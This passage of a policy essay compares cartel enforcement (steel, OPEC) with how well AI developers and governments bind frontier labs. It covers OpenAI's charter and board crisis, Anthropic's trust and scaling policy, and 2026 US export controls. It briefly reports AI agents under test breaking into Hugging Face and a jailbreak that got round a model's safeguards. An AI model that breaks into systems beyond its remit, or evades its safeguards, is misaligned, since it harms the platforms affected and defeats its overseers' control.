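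A fine of $4 might well have restrained Germany if the others could have insisted on it. But they cared more about keeping Germany in the cartel than about collecting its money, and the Germans knew it. Under the repeated-dealing condition, Germany's loss from leaving depended on how the others would respond, and they showed early on that they would pay to keep it in.

The first agreement lasted about four years. In the data that Levenstein and Suslow reproduce, two revivals followed, one of six months in 1930 and one of about two months in 1931, before a new cartel began in 1933 and lasted six years. The Depression had cut demand for steel sharply. The steel cartel is the only one of their case studies in which a visible fall in demand ended a cartel, so the weak fines weren't the only cause.

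Barbezat concludes that the 1926 cartel limited trade between its members but never managed to fix their shares of production. The trade limits helped all of them, because each country's steelmakers could run a cartel at home without foreign steel undercutting it. The Germans, the cartel's strongest member, paid reduced fines, produced roughly what they liked and stayed in because they wanted the protected market.

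### Paying back without blame

The steel fund was an early compensation scheme, in which members who sell more than their quota compensate those who sell less. Modern cartels usually do this with goods instead of cash, because payments between competitors leave evidence for prosecutors. The makers of vitamin A checked their sales through the year, and anyone selling ahead of quota had to slow down. A producer still well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others to cover their shortfall. Citric acid producers had a similar rule.

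Suppose a product sells for 10 and costs 4 to make. One company sells 66 units against a quota of 60, and another sells 34 against a quota of 40. The first has made an extra profit of 6 × 6 = 36. It now has to buy 6 units from the second at the cartel price, for 60. Making those units itself would have cost 24, so the purchase leaves it 36 worse off and transfers all its extra profit to the company that fell short.

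Under the scheme, nobody has to decide whether the first company cheated or was lucky, which is the central difficulty in Green and Porter's model. The company only has to settle the difference. This requires reliable sales figures, and in 80 percent of the 81 cartels, members exchanged information to monitor one another, sometimes through outside auditors.

About a third of the cartels used compensation, and they were significantly less likely to break up of their own accord. The 19 percent that retaliated against members were significantly more likely to break up this way. These correlations don't prove that either practice affected whether cartels survived, because companies that trust one another enough to settle up every year might have lasted anyway, and companies start price wars when they are already quarrelling. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that trust probably explains part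 of the result.

Like the steel fund, compensation works only if the company that owes the most agrees to pay. If that company is the largest member, the others may again prefer to renegotiate. The scheme removes the gain from overselling while everyone stays in, but it doesn't stop a member from leaving.

### When the largest producer is the enforcer

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) does not fine its members. Its largest producer, Saudi Arabia, has done most of the enforcing and has had good reasons to do so.

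Suppose oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $10 to produce, and each extra half million barrels a day lowers the price by $3. A country that sells 1 million barrels a day and adds half a million earns $23.5 million a day on the new oil and loses $3 million on the old, so it gains by cheating. A country that sells 10 million earns the same $23.5 million on the new oil but loses $30 million on the old, so it would keep to its quota even if nobody were watching. Stopping another country from adding half a million barrels also saves the large producer $30 million a day, but saves the small one only $3 million.

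A large producer in this position polices the others for its own benefit. German steelmakers had an even larger share of their cartel than Saudi Arabia has of OPEC's output, but others still had to restrain them. They sold much of their steel at home, where tariffs and their own domestic cartel supported the price, so producing more probably cost them less revenue on their existing sales. Levenstein and Suslow cite some economists who think that a large, low-cost firm generally steadies a cartel and others who think that smaller members can't discipline it.

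Saudi Arabia first tried to support the price by itself. As other OPEC members exceeded their quotas in the early 1980s and new producers such as Britain and Norway expanded, it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. This rewarded the members who cheated, because they sold more oil at a price that Saudi cuts were supporting. The Saudis then gave up, raised production and offered contracts that guaranteed refiners a profit. Oil fell from about $27 a barrel in late 1985 to around $10 in mid-1986. That December the members agreed on new quotas.

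The second great price war involved Russia, which is not in OPEC but had coordinated output with it since 2016 through the wider OPEC+ alliance. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Russia refused to join a further cut. Saudi Arabia offered discounts and promised to pump more than 12 million barrels a day, and the price of oil fell by about a quarter in one day. Five weeks later Russia and the others agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest reduction ever. The Saudi threat surely helped, but demand had also collapsed, storage tanks were filling and President Trump was pressing both governments to settle.

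Both episodes hurt Saudi Arabia badly, which is why it seldom starts price wars. Companies also fight price wars, on a smaller scale. In a cartel for insulated heating pipes, the Danish producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. Prices in the main markets fell by 20 percent in the fight that followed, but the producers kept meeting.

Since 2020, OPEC+ has also used a kind of compensation, in which countries that exceed their quotas promise deeper cuts later. They don't have to buy anyone's oil or pay any money. A promise of future cuts is much weaker than an immediate payment, especially from a country that has just broken its previous promise. Iraq and Kazakhstan have repeatedly overproduced while still owing cuts from earlier months.

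### OPEC after the Emirates left

The United Arab Emirates, one of OPEC's largest producers, left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 after 59 years of membership. Its exit reduced OPEC to eleven members and, based on US government figures, could cut the group's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 percent (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026). The Emirates had spent heavily on new capacity and wanted to use it. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) traces the decision to years of growing tension.

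The timing may also be related to the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The fighting slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf, which may have weakened Saudi Arabia's usual threat to flood the market. A bromine cartel broke down in a similar way during the First World War. Dow Chemical had kept out of the markets reserved for its German partners, but began selling there once it was clear that they could no longer export from Europe and so could not punish it.

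MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that the Emirates pumped 3.917 million barrels a day in September, by OPEC's figures. That was 470,000 more than their old quota would have allowed. The International Energy Agency expected 4.4 million for September, and the Emirates' state oil company disputes the data. With oil prices high and the Saudis limited in how much more they can export, leaving OPEC has done the Emirates little harm so far.

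OPEC+ has kept working since the UAE withdrew. In August, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) found it surprisingly able to act, although its members were still arguing over quotas. Seven countries now set the main production targets together. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, they agreed on about 31.01 million barrels a day for December, of which Saudi Arabia may produce 10.48 million, Russia 9.95 million and Iraq 4.43 million. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reports that they met again on 29 November without announcing targets for 2027, and that Iraq is negotiating for a higher ceiling.

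Saudi Arabia is keeping within its quota, but this is poor evidence that the quota restrains it. In September every remaining Gulf member of OPEC+ except Oman pumped less than its limit, during a war that had disrupted their exports. The real test of the quotas will come once the Gulf producers can ship freely again, with the Emirates outside the agreement and able to take any sales the others give up.

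## Have leading AI developers been bound by their own rules?

Saudi Arabia polices OPEC's quotas because it profits from a higher oil price. Leading AI developers have promised to limit themselves even when that would cost them money, and have set up boards, trusts and committees to hold them to those promises. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that it got an ethics board. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, later gave a trust the right to choose most of its directors.

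These companies also need enormous sums from investors. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three end up putting money ahead of mission whenever the two conflict.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

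OpenAI made an unusual promise for a company. It said it would stop competing with a rival and help it win if the rival shared its values, cared about safety and was close enough to building AGI. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival met these conditions, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Nobody else had a right to demand that it stop. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely at the front of the field, which is roughly the situation the promise was written for, and neither had stopped competing to help the other.

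In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that left out the promise in the company's 2018 charter. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the new statement, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he does not say what would start one. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or only stopped repeating it. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" also disappeared from the mission.

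### Five days in November 2023

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns and left legal control with the nonprofit's board. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft invested about $13 billion but did not get a seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. Microsoft heard about the dismissal minutes before the public did.

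Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. Microsoft also offered to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman.

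The letter worked much like the oath to the twenty-five barons. Each person could see that others had signed, and so had reason to expect them to act. But this coalition formed to protect the ruler from his enforcers. Microsoft's offer also removed most of the risk of joining.

Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Sutskever testified that another director, Helen Toner, had told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her claim had a legal basis, since the nonprofit owed nothing to shareholders. But it was a weak threat, because the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board overseeing them.

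The firing of Altman in November 2023 is an imperfect test of safety rules. A law firm hired to review the episode found that the directors had acted within their authority, and that they had lost trust in Altman for reasons other than product safety or the pace of development. The directors also told the staff very little. If Weingast is right about clear limits, they might have kept more support had they been able to point to a known rule that Altman had broken. Even so, a board has much less power than its legal documents suggest if nearly everyone it governs can desert it.

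### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee charities and could have sued to stop the change. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation in which OpenAI revised its plan and made concessions.

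Under the deal of October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI promised the two states that:

- on safety and security, directors would consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests
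- a safety committee of the Foundation could halt the release of a model
- the states would get advance notice of major changes in governance
- the Foundation would add a director who did not also sit on the company's board.

The charter had no outside enforcer, but these promises have two. Their weak point is the body that has to apply them day to day. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, says that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the extra director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, though it was also what the states had asked for.

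In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the models were still experimental, and a safety promise tied to release doesn't cover what a model does before then. Delaware's justice department later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued both the company and the Foundation.

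The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid halting a valuable product. It has $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), and most of that is its stake in OpenAI. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold the whole stake. Selling would reduce this conflict of interest, although most of the Foundation's directors would still owe duties to both organisations.

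The restructuring also changed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the old terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, which gave the board unusual leverage over its largest investor. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any AGI declaration, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one.

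The panel was neutral, but it would settle a dispute about money and had no power over safety. The two companies could also change its role at any time by mutual agreement. In April 2026 they agreed that the payments would run until 2030 regardless of technical progress, which left the panel with much less to decide.

### A donor goes to court

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. His demands were the most drastic anyone had taken to court. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

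Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

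The case is therefore little evidence of whether a court would enforce a founding mission, but it shows how hard it is to get a court to consider the question. OpenAI said its first duty was to humanity, but humanity cannot sue. A donor can try, but OpenAI changed gradually, in 2019, 2023 and 2025, so it was not obvious when a donor should have concluded that the promise was broken. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest because he owned a competing AI company.

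### DeepMind's search for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained an ethics board and a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership. The board reportedly met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and seems to have done little after that. Musk, who attended, helped launch OpenAI as a competitor a few months later.

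DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to get a separate legal structure, something like a nonprofit's, so that Google could not control the most powerful systems alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that spring. A panel mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

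DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google, when they could have gone elsewhere. Afterwards they needed Google's computers and money, and in 2019 Google wrote off more than £1 billion that DeepMind owed it. If Google broke the terms of the sale, the founders' only real sanction was to resign. Outsiders could not help enforce the terms because they had never seen them.

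In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He had once asked for the restriction on military use, so he may have changed his mind as well as lost bargaining power.

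### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it did not think this was enough. The legal form allows directors to consider the public, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that it does not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. The trust is meant to fill that gap. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. As of October 2026, four seats were filled.

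Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out an unusual division of votes:

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1 percent on general matters, including electing the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
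| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9 percent |

The first three classes carry no right to profits. Outside investors therefore can't buy control, which should protect the company's mission from a hostile bidder or an impatient fund. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they think Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can advise against the release or replace directors.

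Before the share sale, the trustees had not fully used even their power to appoint directors. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counts seven board seats in early October, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could have given their appointees a majority by filling the empty seat.

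The trust is also easier to remove than it looks. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to change its terms, including one that lets a large majority of stockholders do so without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly, and called the trust an experiment. The required majority was to grow over time, as more powerful technology made a firm commitment more important. The trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders could not check the conditions.

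Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' special share disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

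The people Anthropic's trust supervises could, on this reading, get rid of it, a power King John did not have over the twenty-five barons. There is a decent argument for allowing this, because Simon de Montfort's council showed that an enforcer nobody can remove may become the new problem. But a safeguard that depends on the founders' tolerance is strongest when they agree with it. The trust has never had a public fight with them, so it is, in the terms used earlier, an untested promise.

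### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a developer changing a limit as it got closer to it. The policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into levels of danger and ties each level to security and safety measures. If a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic must protect it better against theft and block dangerous requests. The wording on what happens when the measures aren't ready has changed a good deal:

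| Version | When Anthropic would pause | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its safety measures | An extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, and after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | During training, if a model reached a danger threshold before the required security was in place | Another developer passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
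| February 2026 | If it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant | Either belief being absent |

The early versions did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic met its security standard for the release, but about a week earlier it had narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against some sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

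Anthropic gave several reasons for the change in 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors pressed ahead. A careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace. Tests of dangerous abilities had also proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. And Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, but this had mostly not happened.

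Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when rivals don't pause, because a developer gives up little by pausing when everyone else has. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that he understood the reasoning but feared that danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

The disagreement is about how much more risk rivals would take if Anthropic paused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's work adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' work adds 4, for a total of 7. A pause would cut Anthropic's share to 1. If the rivals' share then rises to 7, the total is 8 and the pause has increased the risk. If their share rises only to 5, the total is 6 and the pause has reduced it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and under the new policy Anthropic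 makes the estimate, though it would lose money by pausing.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases, and a plan for improving its safeguards. This improved verification but weakened the limit on Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the 2026 share filing, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

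### What came of the Seoul commitments?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which a risk became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The commitments named no one to judge a breach and set no penalty.

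By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI produced a draft on time but didn't finish the final version until August 2025, three months after its own target date. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. The companies never agreed to these demanding standards, so a low score is evidence of a weak framework but not necessarily of a broken promise.

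It is harder to tell whether any developer has broken its own rules. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it had honoured them, and the parliamentarians had no one to take the complaint to. The two sides disagreed partly over whether the model had been released when the public could use it but Google still called it experimental. Leeson and Suarez saw the same difficulty in the forest clauses of 1215, where the two sides had never agreed on what would count as a violation.

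Companies have also written exceptions into their own rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The naval treaties similarly released the other powers if one withdrew, but those powers had two years' notice. An AI developer can decide by itself that a rival has fallen short, and may know little about what the rival has done.

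### Can a company be bound by a text it can rewrite?

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it called a constitution for Claude, its AI model. The document explains the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

Andy Hall, a political economist who studies constitutions and has helped design oversight bodies for Meta, admires the document Anthropic wrote for Claude. He objects to calling it a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can replace it at any time. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and abolished torture but left nothing that would bind his successors. Instructing Claude to resist Anthropic gives little protection, because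 Anthropic could retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company does.

Hall notes that two of the industry's own founders, Brockman and Sutskever, made a similar point in 2017 when they warned Musk against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Hall thinks a company has to be constrained before it gets very powerful systems because, as in the power shift problem, it may be able to resist constraints afterwards.

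He suggests starting with an outside board of five to seven members, with a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. A board vote or an employee petition could delay a release for 90 days. He answers the objection that one company can't bear this burden alone by saying it could offer to accept the board once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept equivalents. He does not explain why a company would keep such a contract if it became too strong to sue.

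A month after Anthropic published its constitution, a dispute with the American military tested the company's principles. The Defense Department demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the department had never publicly given an American company. Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence against Lévesque's conclusion that money always wins. But Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the constitution played no part in the dispute, since Anthropic had said the document need not cover military models. The limits were in a contract with the customer. Anthropic was restricting the government's use of Claude, so its refusal is weak evidence that anyone can restrain Anthropic.

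The main reply to Hall is that nobody yet knows the right rules, so fixing them now would be a mistake. In *Our principles*, Altman recalls that OpenAI once worried about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks harmless. He says the worry was misplaced, but that OpenAI learned from it to release systems in stages. A company that had permanently bound itself to its 2019 views would have learned less. Anthropic's difficulty in telling when a model had crossed a danger threshold also suggests that the right rules are not yet known.

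That is a good argument for rules that can change, but it doesn't show that the company should be able to change them alone. Hall's complaint is about who can change the rules. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times, but a president can't do it by himself.

The reply is stronger in its other claim, that a published rule creates expectations even if its author can rewrite it. Journalists and critics could show exactly what Anthropic had given up in 2026 because the 2023 version was public. They could not do the same with DeepMind's terms, which were secret. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's assurances that it kept its tests under strict control as part of a claim that the company misled the public.

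How much this helps depends on the wording. Outsiders could have checked the 2023 promise, at least roughly, by asking whether Anthropic's safety measures had kept up with its models. The 2026 version depends on whether Anthropic's leaders believe they are ahead in the race and how large they think the risk is. If they carry on with a dangerous model, they can say they did not think they were ahead, and it would be very hard to prove them wrong.

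## Can governments bind a leading AI developer?

Anthropic could weaken its promise to pause without anyone else's consent, but it can't rewrite a law that way. In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market within hours by sending a single letter. But it relied on a power that Congress had designed for other purposes, and it had published no rule about which models were too dangerous to sell.

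### Two models withdrawn overnight

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. No law let the government hold back such a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though doing so would have worsened its already poor relationship with the White House.

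President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

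Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

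The two sides still disagree about the reason. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known and all ones that other companies' models could also find. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington research centre.

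On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the letter (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

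OpenAI restricted a release at the government's request, without an order. It had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but instead released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

### Power without published rules

This episode shows that a state can act quickly against a leading developer, whereas King John's barons had to wait forty days before seizing anything. The complaint is that the government had no clear rule to enforce.

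Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered every foreigner. The government had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

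Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department might argue that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

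There was also little formal process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. When asked how the government would persuade the next developer to cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order, which made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive.

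The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. With the text still secret, it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a developer could share a model with a foreign government. Conner's earlier piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, made the same case and pointed out that officials could secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other.

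The best defence of the government is that it faced a possible emergency and used the powers it had, because a new statute would have taken too long. Even Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have done the same. But a secret rule is a poor way to bind a company in the long run. Weingast's argument about clear limits applies here, because a developer can't know how to stay within a limit that is kept secret. It can learn from June to avoid antagonising the officials who send the letters, but that may or may not make its models safer.

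### Which powers would survive a stronger company?

A government's power over a company can weaken because the company grows richer and can absorb bigger penalties, or because the state comes to need the company, so that any punishment hurts the state as well.

An invented example shows how a country's need for a model affects the decision to withdraw it. Officials find a flaw with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. They could remove the danger by withdrawing the model for 19 days, as in June. If the country loses $0.2 billion for each day without the model, withdrawal costs $3.8 billion, which is less than the expected loss. If banks, hospitals and the army come to rely on the model and the daily loss rises to $1 billion, withdrawal costs $19 billion, and officials will probably leave it running. In the repeated-dealing condition, q has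 fallen even though the government has the same legal powers.

**Licences** work well against even a very rich company, because it needs permission before it acts and official delay hurts it. They work less well when the government needs the company's model, because ministers who want it will press the regulator to approve it. The United States has no licensing law for AI, and Just Security expects that courts would immediately block a permit scheme without a statute behind it. If judges treat a model's output as speech, the statute would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court.

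Export controls hurt a developer most when it sells worldwide and employs foreign researchers, so its commercial growth can make the controls more effective. They would do much less to a developer that kept its best model for its own American staff. The controls can also weaken when the government needs people to use the model. The first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were those whose work the government most wanted to protect.

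**Procurement** is the weakest way for governments to bind a leading AI developer. Government contracts matter less to a company as its other income grows, and a state can't credibly threaten to stop buying something it needs. When the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company still kept its limits on how its models could be used and went to court.

**Liability**, the duty to pay for harm, works somewhat better against a rich company because it can pay larger damages. But a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the threat of damages gives a company no further reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for.

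**Controlling chips and power** lets a government act before a model exists. Large data centres are hard to hide and usually need a connection to the grid. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Existing chips would keep running, and a rich developer could build abroad. Cutting the electricity to a working data centre is faster, but much harder to order once public services run on the same machines.

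**Penalties on officers** may withstand a company's wealth best, because the company can pay an executive's fine but can't serve their prison sentence. Like the ministers whom Parliament held responsible after 1688, executives have less to gain from a breach than the organisation they work for. Wilful violation of US export controls already carries up to 20 years in prison, which may help explain why Anthropic so quickly obeyed an order it thought was wrong. But prosecutors may decline to bring a case if the state needs the company, and a president can pardon federal crimes, though not state ones.

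### The laws in force

The European Union has the strongest AI statute that applies to frontier developers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can make it withdraw a model from the European market.

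California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law makes a voluntary policy legally binding, but the developer still writes the policy and can change it by publishing the change and the reasons for it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

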